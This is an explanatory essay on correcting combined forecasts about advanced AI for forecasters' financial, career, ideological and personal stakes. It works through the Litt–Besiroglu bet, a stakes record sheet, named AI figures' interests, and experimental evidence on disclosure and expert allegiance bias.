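# Correcting for forecasters' personal stakes when combining predictions about advanced AI

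## Personal stakes and how they enter a forecast

Forecasts of advanced AI estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, or how likely some consequence is by a given date. Nobody has a long record of similar events to extrapolate from, so analysts usually ask many people and combine their answers into a single forecast, called an aggregate, such as the mean or median. Most of the people who know enough to be worth asking also stand to gain or lose something depending on the answer. They hold shares in AI companies, live on grants for AI safety, teach a skill that AI may take over, or have argued in public for years that AI is overrated. Correcting for such stakes means estimating how much they have biased the aggregate and removing that bias without discarding what those people know.

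A bet from March 2025 illustrates most of the difficulties. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, and Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, disagreed online about how soon AI would do first-rate mathematics. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Besiroglu staked $250 that by 2030 an AI could write a paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, and Litt staked $750 that it could not. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets out the terms, which allowed up to $100,000 of computing per paper and made Litt the judge. Someone who takes Litt's side and puts the chance of such a paper at p expects to win 250(1 − p) − 750p dollars, which is positive only when p is below 25%. So presumably Litt thought the chance was under 25% and Besiroglu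 thought it was over 25%.

Besiroglu and Litt both had personal stakes in the question beyond the bet. A month later, Besiroglu announced that he would leave Epoch AI, the research organisation he had co-founded, to lead Mechanize, a startup. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Mechanize's aim is the "full automation of all work". A founder's shares in such a company are worth more if automation comes soon. The same event stands to upend Litt's profession. Litt (2026) wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* that AI will require "a radical rethinking of our profession". But he also told Be Giant that from a scientific point of view it was probably better that he lost, so it is unclear which outcome his stake favours.

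### What counts as a stake

A stake is anything a forecaster gains or loses from the predicted event happening, or from the forecast being believed. A forecaster can have one kind of stake without the other. A shareholder profits if powerful AI arrives. A safety organisation may attract donations if people expect powerful AI to arrive, whether or not it does, and a well-known sceptic keeps a reputation for good sense as long as people think it is far off.

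Career stakes include jobs, grants, promotion and standing among colleagues. Financial holdings are easier to quantify. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026, its employees' options and other equity were worth nearly a quarter of a trillion dollars at the offer price, according to a regulatory filing cited in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). The company had about 5,300 employees, and *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) put the average employee's wealth from the listing at over $40 million, compared with the $250 in Besiroglu's bet.

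Ideology covers commitment to a movement or worldview, such as the belief that AI endangers humanity, that progress should go faster, or that current methods are a dead end. An ideological stake can remain after a financial one is gone. Fore reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces their personal gain, but the causes they support would still benefit from a higher share price.

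The remaining kind of stake is hope or fear about one's own survival or humanity's. Someone who hopes AI will cure the diseases of old age in time to save them has a reason to want advanced AI to arrive early, while someone who expects it to kill everyone has a reason to want it to arrive late. One person can also have conflicting stakes. For example, an employee of an AI company may fear extinction but own shares that gain value as AI advances.

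### Four routes into an aggregate

Forecasters' personal stakes can distort a combined forecast by affecting who enters the field, what people come to believe, what they choose to report, and whose forecasts get published.

People who expect fast progress are more likely to take up AI research, so the profession can lean toward early dates even if nobody changes their mind or shades an answer. This is a selection effect, a distortion that comes from who is present. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* looks for it in the MIRI dataset, an older collection of public predictions about human-level AI. Researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, gave median dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers. People outside the field gave later dates still, though the samples were small. The aggregate also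 leans early because AI and AGI researchers made 29 of the 41 statements since 2000. Besiroglu's case fits this route as well as any other, since he made his bet before he announced his company, Mechanize, and may have founded it because he expected automation soon.

Personal stakes can also affect what forecasters believe. Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one has reason to want, and desirability bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it. For example, a shareholder might accept a test result while a sceptic looks for a flaw in it, and both would then sincerely report what they think.

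Strategic reporting means stating a forecast that differs from one's belief in order to gain something. An executive raising money might do it, or a campaigner who wants attention for a danger. Forecasting prizes can cause it too. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) notes that, under the usual scoring, the best strategy for a contestant who cares only about winning a tournament involves untruthful predictions. Moving one's most uncertain forecast from 50% to 0% or 100% worsens one's score on average, but half the time it puts the contestant ahead of every honest rival of equal skill. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) included players of this type in its simulated tournaments.

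Publication can also bias the sample of forecasts. AI Impacts (2015) argues that people who expect human-level AI within a decade worry about it more than people who expect it in a century, and so talk and write about it more. Publishers also prefer startling claims. Even careful record-keeping can bias the sample. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor once bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the MIRI dataset recorded a prediction by Kurzweil but none by Kapor. The Litt bet could easily be misrecorded in the same way. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys, where people answer whether or not they feel they have news, and estimated that the combined effect on median dates was less than a decade. This estimate is very rough, and other differences between the two groups could account for some of the effect.

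The route by which a personal stake enters a forecast matters because a remedy for one route can be useless against another. Paying for accuracy gives a strategic forecaster a reason to be honest, but it does much less to correct someone who already believes the distorted number, and it does not change who joined the field. Subtracting an estimated bias may repair a sincere forecast, but a strategic forecaster who knows that the analyst will subtract 10 points can add 10 more. Adding outsiders to a panel helps against selective entry. The remedy for selective publication is to survey a fixed list of people regardless of their views, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI forecasts, does, because adjusting the published forecasts cannot recover those that were never written down.

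### Averages and scores

All the corrections use a few simple tools. Suppose five people put the chance of some AI milestone at 10%, 15%, 25%, 40% and 85%.

- The mean is the sum divided by the number of forecasts, here 35%. If the highest forecaster moves from 85% to 95%, the mean rises to 37%.
- The median is the middle forecast, here 25%. The same move leaves it where it was.
- Log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), a scale on which an analyst can shift a probability without leaving the range from 0 to 1. Adding 1 to the log odds takes 25% to about 48% and 90% to about 96%, whereas adding 23 percentage points to 90% would give an impossible 113%.
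- The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 25% scores 0.5625 if the event happens and 0.0625 if it does not.
- A proper scoring rule is a reward under which a risk-neutral person with no other stake does best by reporting their true belief. The Brier score is one: a person who believes 25% expects a score of 0.1875 from reporting 25%, 0.21 from reporting 10%, and 0.25 from reporting 50%.

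The condition "with no other stake" is the weak point for AI forecasts, since an outside interest can outweigh the reward for accuracy.

A Brier score also combines different faults into one number. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained versions of a language model to forecast, rewarding each with a different scoring rule, and split each version's improvement into reduced bias, better information and reduced noise. The version trained on the Brier score gained more from better information than any other version, while a version trained on a differently shaped rule gained most from reduced bias. Two panels with the same Brier score may therefore need different corrections.

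### Why a larger panel does not help

The usual defence of averaging is that individual errors cancel. To see when they do, write each forecast as

forecast = truth + shared bias + individual noise

where "truth" is the probability that a person with all the available evidence and no stake would give. The shared bias b is the same for everyone. The noise is independent from person to person, averages zero, and has a typical size s. In the mean of n forecasts the noise shrinks and the bias stays, so the typical (root-mean-square) error is √(b² + s²/n). With noise of 20 points, the error in points comes out as follows.

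| Forecasters | Shared bias 10 | Shared bias 5 | No shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 20.6 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 11.2 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 10.2 | 5.4 | 2.0 |

Increasing the number of forecasters from 10 to 100 reduces the error from 11.8 points to 10.2, and adding more will never bring it below 10. Four forecasters without the shared bias do slightly better than a hundred with it. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) similarly argues that a panel of less expert but independent judges can beat a more expert panel whose members' errors are correlated.

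In practice people share their biases to a degree. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) shows that when the biases of any two panel members have correlation ρ, a panel of k people removes bias about as well as k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent people would. With a correlation of 0.9, twelve judges remove bias only as well as 1.1 independent ones. Meanwhile their independent noise falls to 0.29 of one person's, so the answers look stable and the panel becomes more confident while staying almost as biased as a single member. An analyst who asks twelve people from one AI company, or twelve from one safety organisation, is in roughly this position.

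Biases in opposite directions cancel fully in an average only when they are equal in total size. If half a panel leans 10 points high and half leans 10 points low, the mean has no bias. If the split is 70 to 30, a bias of 4 points remains. Whoever chooses the panel therefore also influences the bias of its mean, perhaps without knowing it.

Real crowds behave more like the biased columns of the table than the unbiased one. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) compared economists' forecasts with those of simulated unbiased forecasters. The economists' collective forecast beat every individual in about 2% of cases, while the simulated crowd's did so in 16%. It beat most individuals in about 70% of cases, compared with 100% for the simulated crowd. Letting people talk may not help either. In the group experiment of *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026), groups that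 began with a larger common error made worse predictions in all three conditions, even after allowing for each member's own starting error. The common error also increased the weight that members gave to their peers. Forecasters can share an error without having a personal stake. According to *Neutral Pivoting* (2024), judges who rely on the same information share an error that does not shrink as the crowd grows. A shared bias among AI researchers therefore does not prove that money or hope caused it.

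### Stakes and knowledge go together

People with stakes in AI often know more about it, so an analyst who leaves them out also loses what they know. An engineer at a leading company may hold shares in it and also have used a model that outsiders have not seen. Peer review has the same problem. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied grant reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health and found that they were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. On balance, their expertise improved decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them, so replacing these reviewers with impartial ones could have made the decisions worse.

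A gap between two groups' forecasts does not by itself measure bias. Suppose company employees put a milestone at 60% and outside academics put it at 30%. The better estimate may be close to 60% if the employees know something relevant, or close to 30% if they are only hopeful, and the forecasts alone don't show which is true. AI Impacts concedes that expertise is hard to rule out as the reason for the two-decade gap between AGI researchers and their colleagues, though it treats the gap as a probable upper limit on the bias. But if better knowledge should have made the AGI researchers the more cautious group, their bias is larger than the gap.

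Forecasters can disagree even when none of them is biased. *Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) models forecasters who each report an honest expectation based on the part of the evidence they have used. On two real datasets, one of political forecasts and one of students' guesses of people's weights from photographs, the method beat standard aggregators that treat disagreement as measurement error. But it assumes that any bias has already been removed, which is the hard part for AI forecasts.

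Their model suggests a test for bias. Unbiased forecasters can differ widely on one question, but over many questions their average forecasts must agree, because each average has to match how often the events happen. If one group's forecasts are consistently 15 points higher than another's across many questions, at least one group is biased. The test works poorly for AI milestones because most of them depend on the same underlying pace of progress. Fifty questions about 2030 may carry little more information than one, and an insider who correctly expects a fast year will give higher forecasts on all fifty.

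*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) shows that weighted averages, including plain averages, give too little weight to what only one forecaster knows. If ten people have read the same public results and one of them has also seen an unreleased model, the mean gives that person's forecast a tenth of the weight. Discounting the forecast because that person owns shares would reduce its weight further.

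Litt conceded the bet in August 2026, more than three years early, after OpenAI announced that its new model, Astra, had produced significant results on several long-standing problems. No AI paper had yet appeared in the *Annals*, but he expected one very soon. He had already written "I now expect to lose this bet" in a statement that Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quoted in February. He explained the outcome to Be Giant in terms of evidence rather than interests: the abilities that models lacked in 2025 proved easier to add than he had expected, and some proved unnecessary. An analyst who had given Besiroglu's forecast less weight in 2025 because of his commercial interests would have moved the estimate the wrong way. Still, the result does not show that Besiroglu's forecast was unbiased, since anyone who leans towards early dates will look accurate when progress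 is fast.

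## Recording each forecaster's stakes

Any correction for stakes needs a record of what each forecaster stands to gain or lose. The analyst should finish this record before looking at the forecasts. Otherwise, an analyst who sees that someone expects powerful AI by 2028 can too easily think of a motive for that forecast.

### A record sheet

The sheet below has a row for each kind of stake. The last three columns show which way the stake would push a forecast of timelines (when AI will reach some ability), risk (the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction) and benefits (how much good AI will do).

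| Stake | What to write down | Timelines | Risk | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares and options in AI companies | Share of the person's wealth, earliest sale dates, any bets on prices falling | Earlier | Lower | Higher |
| Salary from an AI company | Employer, seniority, contract terms that restrict speech | Earlier | Lower | Higher |
| Grants for AI safety work | Funders, and where the funders' own money comes from | Earlier | Higher | Unclear |
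| Earlier public forecasts | Date, exact wording, how well known they are | Towards the old forecast | Towards the old forecast | Towards the old forecast |
| Membership of a movement | Which one, any post held, for how long | Unclear | Higher in AI safety, lower among those who want faster progress | Higher among those who want faster progress |
| Skills at risk | The occupation, and how hard it would be to change | Unclear | Unclear | Lower |
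| Personal hopes | Illness, age, relatives who might benefit | Earlier | Lower | Higher |
| Personal fears | What the person is afraid of | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The analyst should change these defaults where a forecaster's circumstances differ. For example, a fund manager who has bet against chipmakers gains from late timelines.

Many entries will be "unclear", often because a person's wishes and incentives conflict. The head of an AI safety organisation presumably hopes that the risk is low, so desirability bias would lower their forecast. But donors are likely to give more when the risk looks high, so strategic reporting would raise it. The grants row is based on the financial incentive, and an analyst who thinks wishes matter more would enter the opposite. Fear can also move a forecast either way. A translator who expects AI to take their job might predict a later date because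 the prospect is unpleasant to think about, or an earlier one because they think about little else.

Each entry also needs a date, the rough size of the stake, and a note on whether the forecast will be public. A chief executive's public statement can move a share price, which gives the executive a reason to report strategically. Strategic reporting is unlikely when an engineer answers an anonymous survey, because the answer cannot affect the share price, but wishful thinking is still possible.

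### Anthropic's staff and its critics

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 made its employees' stakes unusually easy to look up. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), citing the final prospectus, reports about 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which are promises of shares at a later date. Each dollar on the share price adds $2.8 billion to the gross value of these 2.8 billion shares, or about $530,000 for each of 5,300 employees. The average is only a rough guide, since former employees may own some of the shares and the holdings are very unequal. Cameron cites an estimate that about 600 early employees have over $100 million each.

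The price also moves a lot. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at $97.17. That fall cut the value of the employees' equity by about $40 billion, or $7.6 million per employee.

Staff could sell 10% of their shares that day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*), but many cannot sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). An employee may therefore have a much larger financial stake when making a forecast in January 2027 than when making one a year later. Until they can sell, their main financial interest is in what investors will believe in spring 2027, which is only loosely connected to whether AI can run a laboratory by 2032.

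*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic matches its employees' donations at up to three to one, and that the co-founders can revoke their pledge to give away most of their equity. The analyst should therefore record the pledge as a mainly ideological stake and note that the founders could still change their minds. The donations also give charities a stake. Pollard reports that nonprofits working on causes from global health to animal welfare hope for some of the money, and they will get more of it if Anthropic's share price stays high. An AI safety organisation that applies for the money has reason to want people to fear AI and also to want an AI company to prosper.

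Forecasters can also have a stake in their employer's competitors. Dina reports that Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%, so a Google researcher paid partly in Alphabet shares has a small indirect stake in Anthropic.

The direction for risk is hard to fill in for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on AI. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of their column, lists Amodei's proposals for legislation, which include mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the laboratories, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested giving the government the power to block training or releases.

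David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for instance by pushing for mandatory audits that only large companies can afford. If Sacks is right, Amodei gains when people believe that AI is dangerous. But a compulsory wait would also delay Anthropic's own products, and talk of catastrophe could put off customers and investors. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so the entry for risk should be "unclear".

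Amodei's personal hopes are easier to record. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that he began as a biologist and wanted better treatments for major diseases, including some that had affected him and his family. He moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the most effective way to speed up that work. This gives him a reason to want AI to arrive early and bring large benefits, one he had long before he owned shares in Anthropic.

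Sacks should have a row on the sheet too. He is a venture capitalist, and *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that he had kept hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI. He denied having a conflict of interest. In a September 2026 interview, reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he suggested that fears of AI harming people were overblown and called them "a panic". A low forecast of risk suits someone who invests in companies that new rules would burden. Recording Amodei's interest in regulation but not Sacks's interest in avoiding it would bias the correction.

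### People who left to forecast, invest or build

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published a forecast of how AI would develop up to 2026, and OpenAI hired him about a year later. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), he could not speculate freely in public while he worked there, and a promised sequel never appeared. An employment contract can therefore keep a forecast out of the public record.

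Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024. That May, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI's exit papers required departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. His equity was worth about $1.7 million, according to Kevin Roose in *The New York Times*, and Kokotajlo said it made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the terms and said it would not take back vested equity. The sheet should therefore show that he may still own the equity but was prepared to lose it, which suggests that the money had little influence on what he said.

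His other stakes are probably stronger by now. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, and his reputation rests largely on expecting powerful AI early. Even so, he has moved his forecast later. Alexander writes that Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still working on the scenario. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that his forecast for AGI had moved to about 2030 by late 2025. The team is best known for warning about AI companies, but one member, Jonas Vollmer, had a financial interest in Anthropic because his venture capital firm had invested in it at an early stage. Alexander put Anthropic's value at $60 billion in 2025, and the company ended its first day on the stock market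 at about $1.75 trillion.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AGI by 2027 was plausible. He disclosed that he had just founded an investment firm focused on AGI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that his fund managed more than $1.5 billion, mainly invested in companies likely to gain from AI, such as chipmakers and power companies, with smaller bets against industries that AI might hurt.

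Aschenbrenner's fund gives him a reason to keep predicting fast progress. But someone who sincerely expected fast progress would buy the same shares, so the fund is also evidence that he believes what he says. Sarma and colleagues similarly treat capital investment as one of the more robust signals about AI, because it reflects the beliefs of people with money at risk. A holding can therefore be a reason both to trust that a forecast is honest and to doubt that it is unbiased. It helps to record whether the forecast or the holding came first, though in Aschenbrenner's case the two appeared at almost the same time.

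The founders of Mechanize, Besiroglu's startup, do not fit the default entries. Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett all came from Epoch AI, and their shares should give them a reason to favour early timelines. But in April 2025, in an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast titled "AGI is still 30 years away", Besiroglu and Erdil argued for later dates than Patel, who had invested in Mechanize. Perhaps the shares had no effect, or perhaps the two founders would have given even later dates without them. An analyst who filled in the sheet after hearing the episode could also have attributed the late dates to the founders' interests, since people who sell automation may want the public to think there is plenty of time to adapt.

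### When the evidence has a sponsor

A forecaster with no stake can still rely on evidence from someone who has one. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed to measure AI's progress. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this, and the public learned of it only on the day in December 2024 when OpenAI announced its o3 model's results.

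This matters to an analyst even if nobody cheated. A high score on a respected test makes many people expect powerful AI sooner, whether or not they have anything to gain. If the score is misleading, they all err in the same direction, and a record of their personal stakes would not reveal the error. The sheet should therefore record the main evidence behind each forecast and who paid for that evidence.

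Sarma and colleagues see a similar problem in the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Most of it comes from researchers at the leading companies, who have incentives to emphasise how much AI contributes. The companies may also be reluctant to share their internal data, because of competition and possible regulation, so the bias could run in either direction. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Complete independence is hard to find, since even RAND, the policy research institute that published their work, says it used language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to write most of the first draft, with researchers directing, checking and revising it.

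### Sceptics and people whose jobs are at risk

Some researchers have founded companies that will do better if the current approach to AI fails. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has argued for years that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which is developing a different kind of system. He had described his alternative in a 2022 paper, so the company cannot have caused his original opinion, though it may make that opinion harder to give up.

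The direction of LeCun's stake depends on the exact question. If a survey asks when language models will match human researchers, his company gains from a late forecast. If the question covers AI of any kind, an early forecast might help him raise money by suggesting that his own method is close to working. An analyst who records only that LeCun is a sceptic would miss this difference.

Mathematicians have less money at stake, but some may fear for their careers. Litt, who bet against Besiroglu, expects AI to force a radical rethinking of his profession. Graduate students without a permanent post have more to lose from such a change than established professors do.

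Forecasters' fears about their careers are hard to use in a correction because they partly result from the forecasts themselves. A student who expects AI to prove most theorems by 2028 will worry about finding a job, so an analyst would find that worried mathematicians predict earlier dates even if fear had no influence on anyone's judgement. The record should separate these feelings from facts that do not depend on the forecast, such as whether someone has a permanent post.

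Here is how the sheet might look for these cases.

| Forecaster | Main stakes | Timelines | Risk | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | Shares, and for some a commitment to AI safety | Earlier | Unclear | Higher |
| Dario Amodei | Shares, regulation that may help or hurt Anthropic, hopes for medicine | Earlier | Unclear | Higher |
| David Sacks | Technology investments, political role | Unclear | Lower | Higher |
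| Daniel Kokotajlo | Reputation, donations to his organisation, possibly OpenAI equity | Earlier | Higher | Unclear |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Investment fund, well-known essay | Earlier | Unclear | Higher |
| Founders of Mechanize | Shares in their startup | Earlier | Lower | Higher |
| AI safety charities | Donations, some perhaps from AI wealth | Earlier | Higher | Unclear |
| Yann LeCun | Company, long record of public statements | Later for language models, otherwise unclear | Lower | Unclear |
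| Early-career mathematicians | Jobs and skills | Unclear | Unclear | Lower |

The timelines entry for Sacks is "unclear" because his investments gain from fast progress, but a belief that very powerful AI is close would strengthen the case for regulation.

### Can incentives explain any forecast?

Six of the nine rows have "earlier" under timelines, and only LeCun's has "later", for one type of AI. This fits a 2019 argument by Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that incentives were making forecasts of AGI too early and that this was misleading people.

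Her first reason was money. The leader of a large project has to claim that it is worth the cost, and an AI project is worth more if success is near. She pointed to the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. The project won more than a billion euros in European funding, and many people considered it a failure by 2013. She also thought fear of falling behind a rival leads to exaggeration. In the 1980s, for example, others used Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government attempt to build intelligent computers, to argue for more AI spending of their own. That project also largely failed.

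Taylor also cited how AI researchers treated critics. When the psychologist Gary Marcus listed things that current methods could not do, some researchers replied that he should propose an alternative or stop complaining. She argued that if only people with their own plan for building AGI may criticise the existing plans, the public will always hear that some plan is about to work. She acknowledged that not all the researchers she quoted were promoting early dates.

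Critics replied that one could write an equally convincing essay about bias towards late dates. Researchers who remember earlier collapses in AI funding may fear another one if the field promises too much. Calling AGI distant also sounds respectable, and it lets people enjoy the importance of their work without thinking about its dangers. Universities and nonprofits have a reason to exaggerate too, since they can offer guidance on any technology that seems powerful and dangerous. If we can find such stories whether or not forecasters are biased, finding one is almost no evidence of bias. Suppose a good story about incentives turns up 95% of the time when a group is biased and 90% when it is not. Finding the story then raises the probability of bias from 50% to only about 51%.

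Taylor answered that she could not honestly have written an equally strong essay for the other side, and that some cases are simply better than others, as they are in court. This is fair, but readers must then judge which story is more convincing, and people tend to be convinced by stories about the other side. Taylor also said that she would have written something different, or nothing, if she had found the technical arguments for early AGI persuasive. Accusations of bias therefore have their own selection effect, because people who agree with a forecast have little reason to investigate who profits from it.

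It is better to fix the direction in advance, as the record sheet does. Suppose 20 forecasters each have a clear entry of "earlier" or "later", and the analyst then checks whether each forecast falls on that side of the panel's median. If stakes and forecasts were unrelated, about 10 would match, and the chance of 15 or more matching would be about 2%. The Mechanize founders would probably count as misses, and the analyst could not reinterpret their stakes afterwards to fit their forecasts. Entries marked "unclear" would count as neither matches nor misses. The calculation assumes that the forecasters are independent, so 20 people from one company would provide much weaker evidence than 20 from different places.

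The analyst must also measure the size of the difference. If people with a stake in early dates have a median of 2031 and the rest have a median of 2033, the stakes would matter little for most decisions, even if they explained the entire gap. A gap of 20 years would matter a great deal. Neither the match nor the size of the difference shows that stakes caused it, because people who expect fast progress go to work for AI companies, and people at AI companies may know more. But unlike Taylor's essay or the replies to it, this test could contradict the views of the person who runs it.

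AI has advanced much faster than most sceptics expected in 2019. Taylor was troubled that 73% of technology executives in one survey expected AGI within ten years, but that forecast now looks far less strange than it did then. The executives may still have been biased, but discounting their forecast for that reason would have made it less accurate, as with Besiroglu's bet.

### What disclosure achieves

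The simplest way to use a record sheet is to publish it next to the forecasts and let readers adjust for each forecaster's stakes themselves, but experiments suggest that this works badly.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate how much money was in jars of coins. The estimators saw each jar briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate estimates. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar more closely. Some advisers also earned more if the estimator was accurate. Others earned more if the estimator guessed high, and in half of these cases the estimator learned this.

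| Condition | Adviser's suggestion | Estimator's final estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser gains from accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
| Adviser gains from high estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical, and they went $2.67 further below the adviser's suggestion than they did without it. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4.00, so the final estimates were $1.33 higher than without disclosure. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggest that advisers exaggerated partly to offset the discount they expected, and partly because the warning made exaggeration feel more acceptable.

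This setting is quite different from AI forecasting, because the advisers' pay depended directly on persuading one person, while an Anthropic engineer gains nothing by persuading whoever runs an anonymous survey. The result is more relevant to executives, fund managers and campaigners who publish their forecasts with a statement of interests. For a survey, a sensible precaution is to collect the forecasts before asking about stakes, and to have someone who has not seen the forecasts record the direction of each stake.

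Readers can also react to a disclosure without considering how good the work is. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent 503 American physicians short summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 responded. The trials had high, medium or low methodological rigour. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary named a drug company as the funder, named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or did not mention funding.

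The physicians were more willing to prescribe the drug when the trial was more rigorous. Compared with a medium-rigour trial, a high-rigour one multiplied the odds of willingness by 3.07, and a low-rigour one multiplied them by 0.64. But company funding reduced their willingness, with an odds ratio of 0.68 compared with no mention of funding and 0.52 compared with NIH funding. If a physician had a 50% chance of being willing to prescribe after an NIH-funded trial, a ratio of 0.52 would mean a 34% chance after an otherwise identical company-funded trial. The physicians also rated company-funded trials as less rigorous, although the methods were the same.

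Company trials lost a similar amount of credit at all three levels of rigour. This could be reasonable if companies influence trials in ways that a summary does not reveal, for example by leaving bad results unpublished. But the physicians could not work out how much credit to take away. Readers who learn that a forecaster owns shares in Anthropic can't work this out either, so some will ignore the shares and others will ignore the forecast.

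A comparison seems to help more than a warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reported later experiments in which people discounted biased advice better when they saw it beside unbiased advice. AI forecasts could likewise show the shareholders' median next to the median of people with similar knowledge and no shares. Such people may be hard to find, since many who know the field well also have a stake in it.

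## Evidence on money and careers from other expert fields

A record of stakes shows which way a forecast might lean, but an analyst also needs some idea of how far. Researchers have estimated the size of this effect in several professions whose members are paid to give opinions. Most of the studies compare experts who have a stake with experts who do not, so the two groups may also differ in what they know or already believed. The clearest evidence comes from forensic psychology, where one team assigned the stakes at random.

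### Psychologists hired by one side

About twenty US states allow courts to confine sex offenders after their sentences end if they seem likely to offend again. Prosecution and defence each hire psychologists to assess the risk, and the assessments tend to favour the side that paid for them. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, give two possible reasons. Lawyers may choose experts who already lean their way (a selection effect), or experts may come to favour the side that hired them, which psychologists call adversarial allegiance.

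In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders from the same files. The experts first trained for two days on two standard instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, scored out of 40, requires judgements such as whether a person is superficially charming. The Static-99R relies more on facts such as age and past convictions. A few weeks later, each expert met a lawyer for about 15 minutes. The lawyer told some experts that he worked for the prosecution and others that he worked for the defence, and he hinted at more paid work to come. Each expert received $400 regardless of the scores they gave.

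The researchers assigned experts to sides at random, so an expert who was generally harsh on offenders was as likely to work for the defence as for the prosecution. Lawyers could not pick sympathetic experts, and neither side had better information. Chance could still put more harsh experts on one side, but a statistical test shows how large a gap between the sides chance would normally produce. A much larger gap must come from what happened after the assignment.

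On the Psychopathy Checklist, the prosecution's experts scored the three main cases about three points higher on average than the defense's. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) reports the effects as d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread among experts. They ran from 0.55 to 0.85 on the Psychopathy Checklist and from 0.14 to 0.42 on the Static-99R. If scores follow a bell curve, the prosecution's expert gives the higher score in 73% of random pairs when d is 0.85 and in 54% when d is 0.14, compared with 50% if sides made no difference. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that in 29% of pairs the prosecution's score on the Psychopathy Checklist was more than six points higher, which ordinary scoring error would produce less than 3% of the time.

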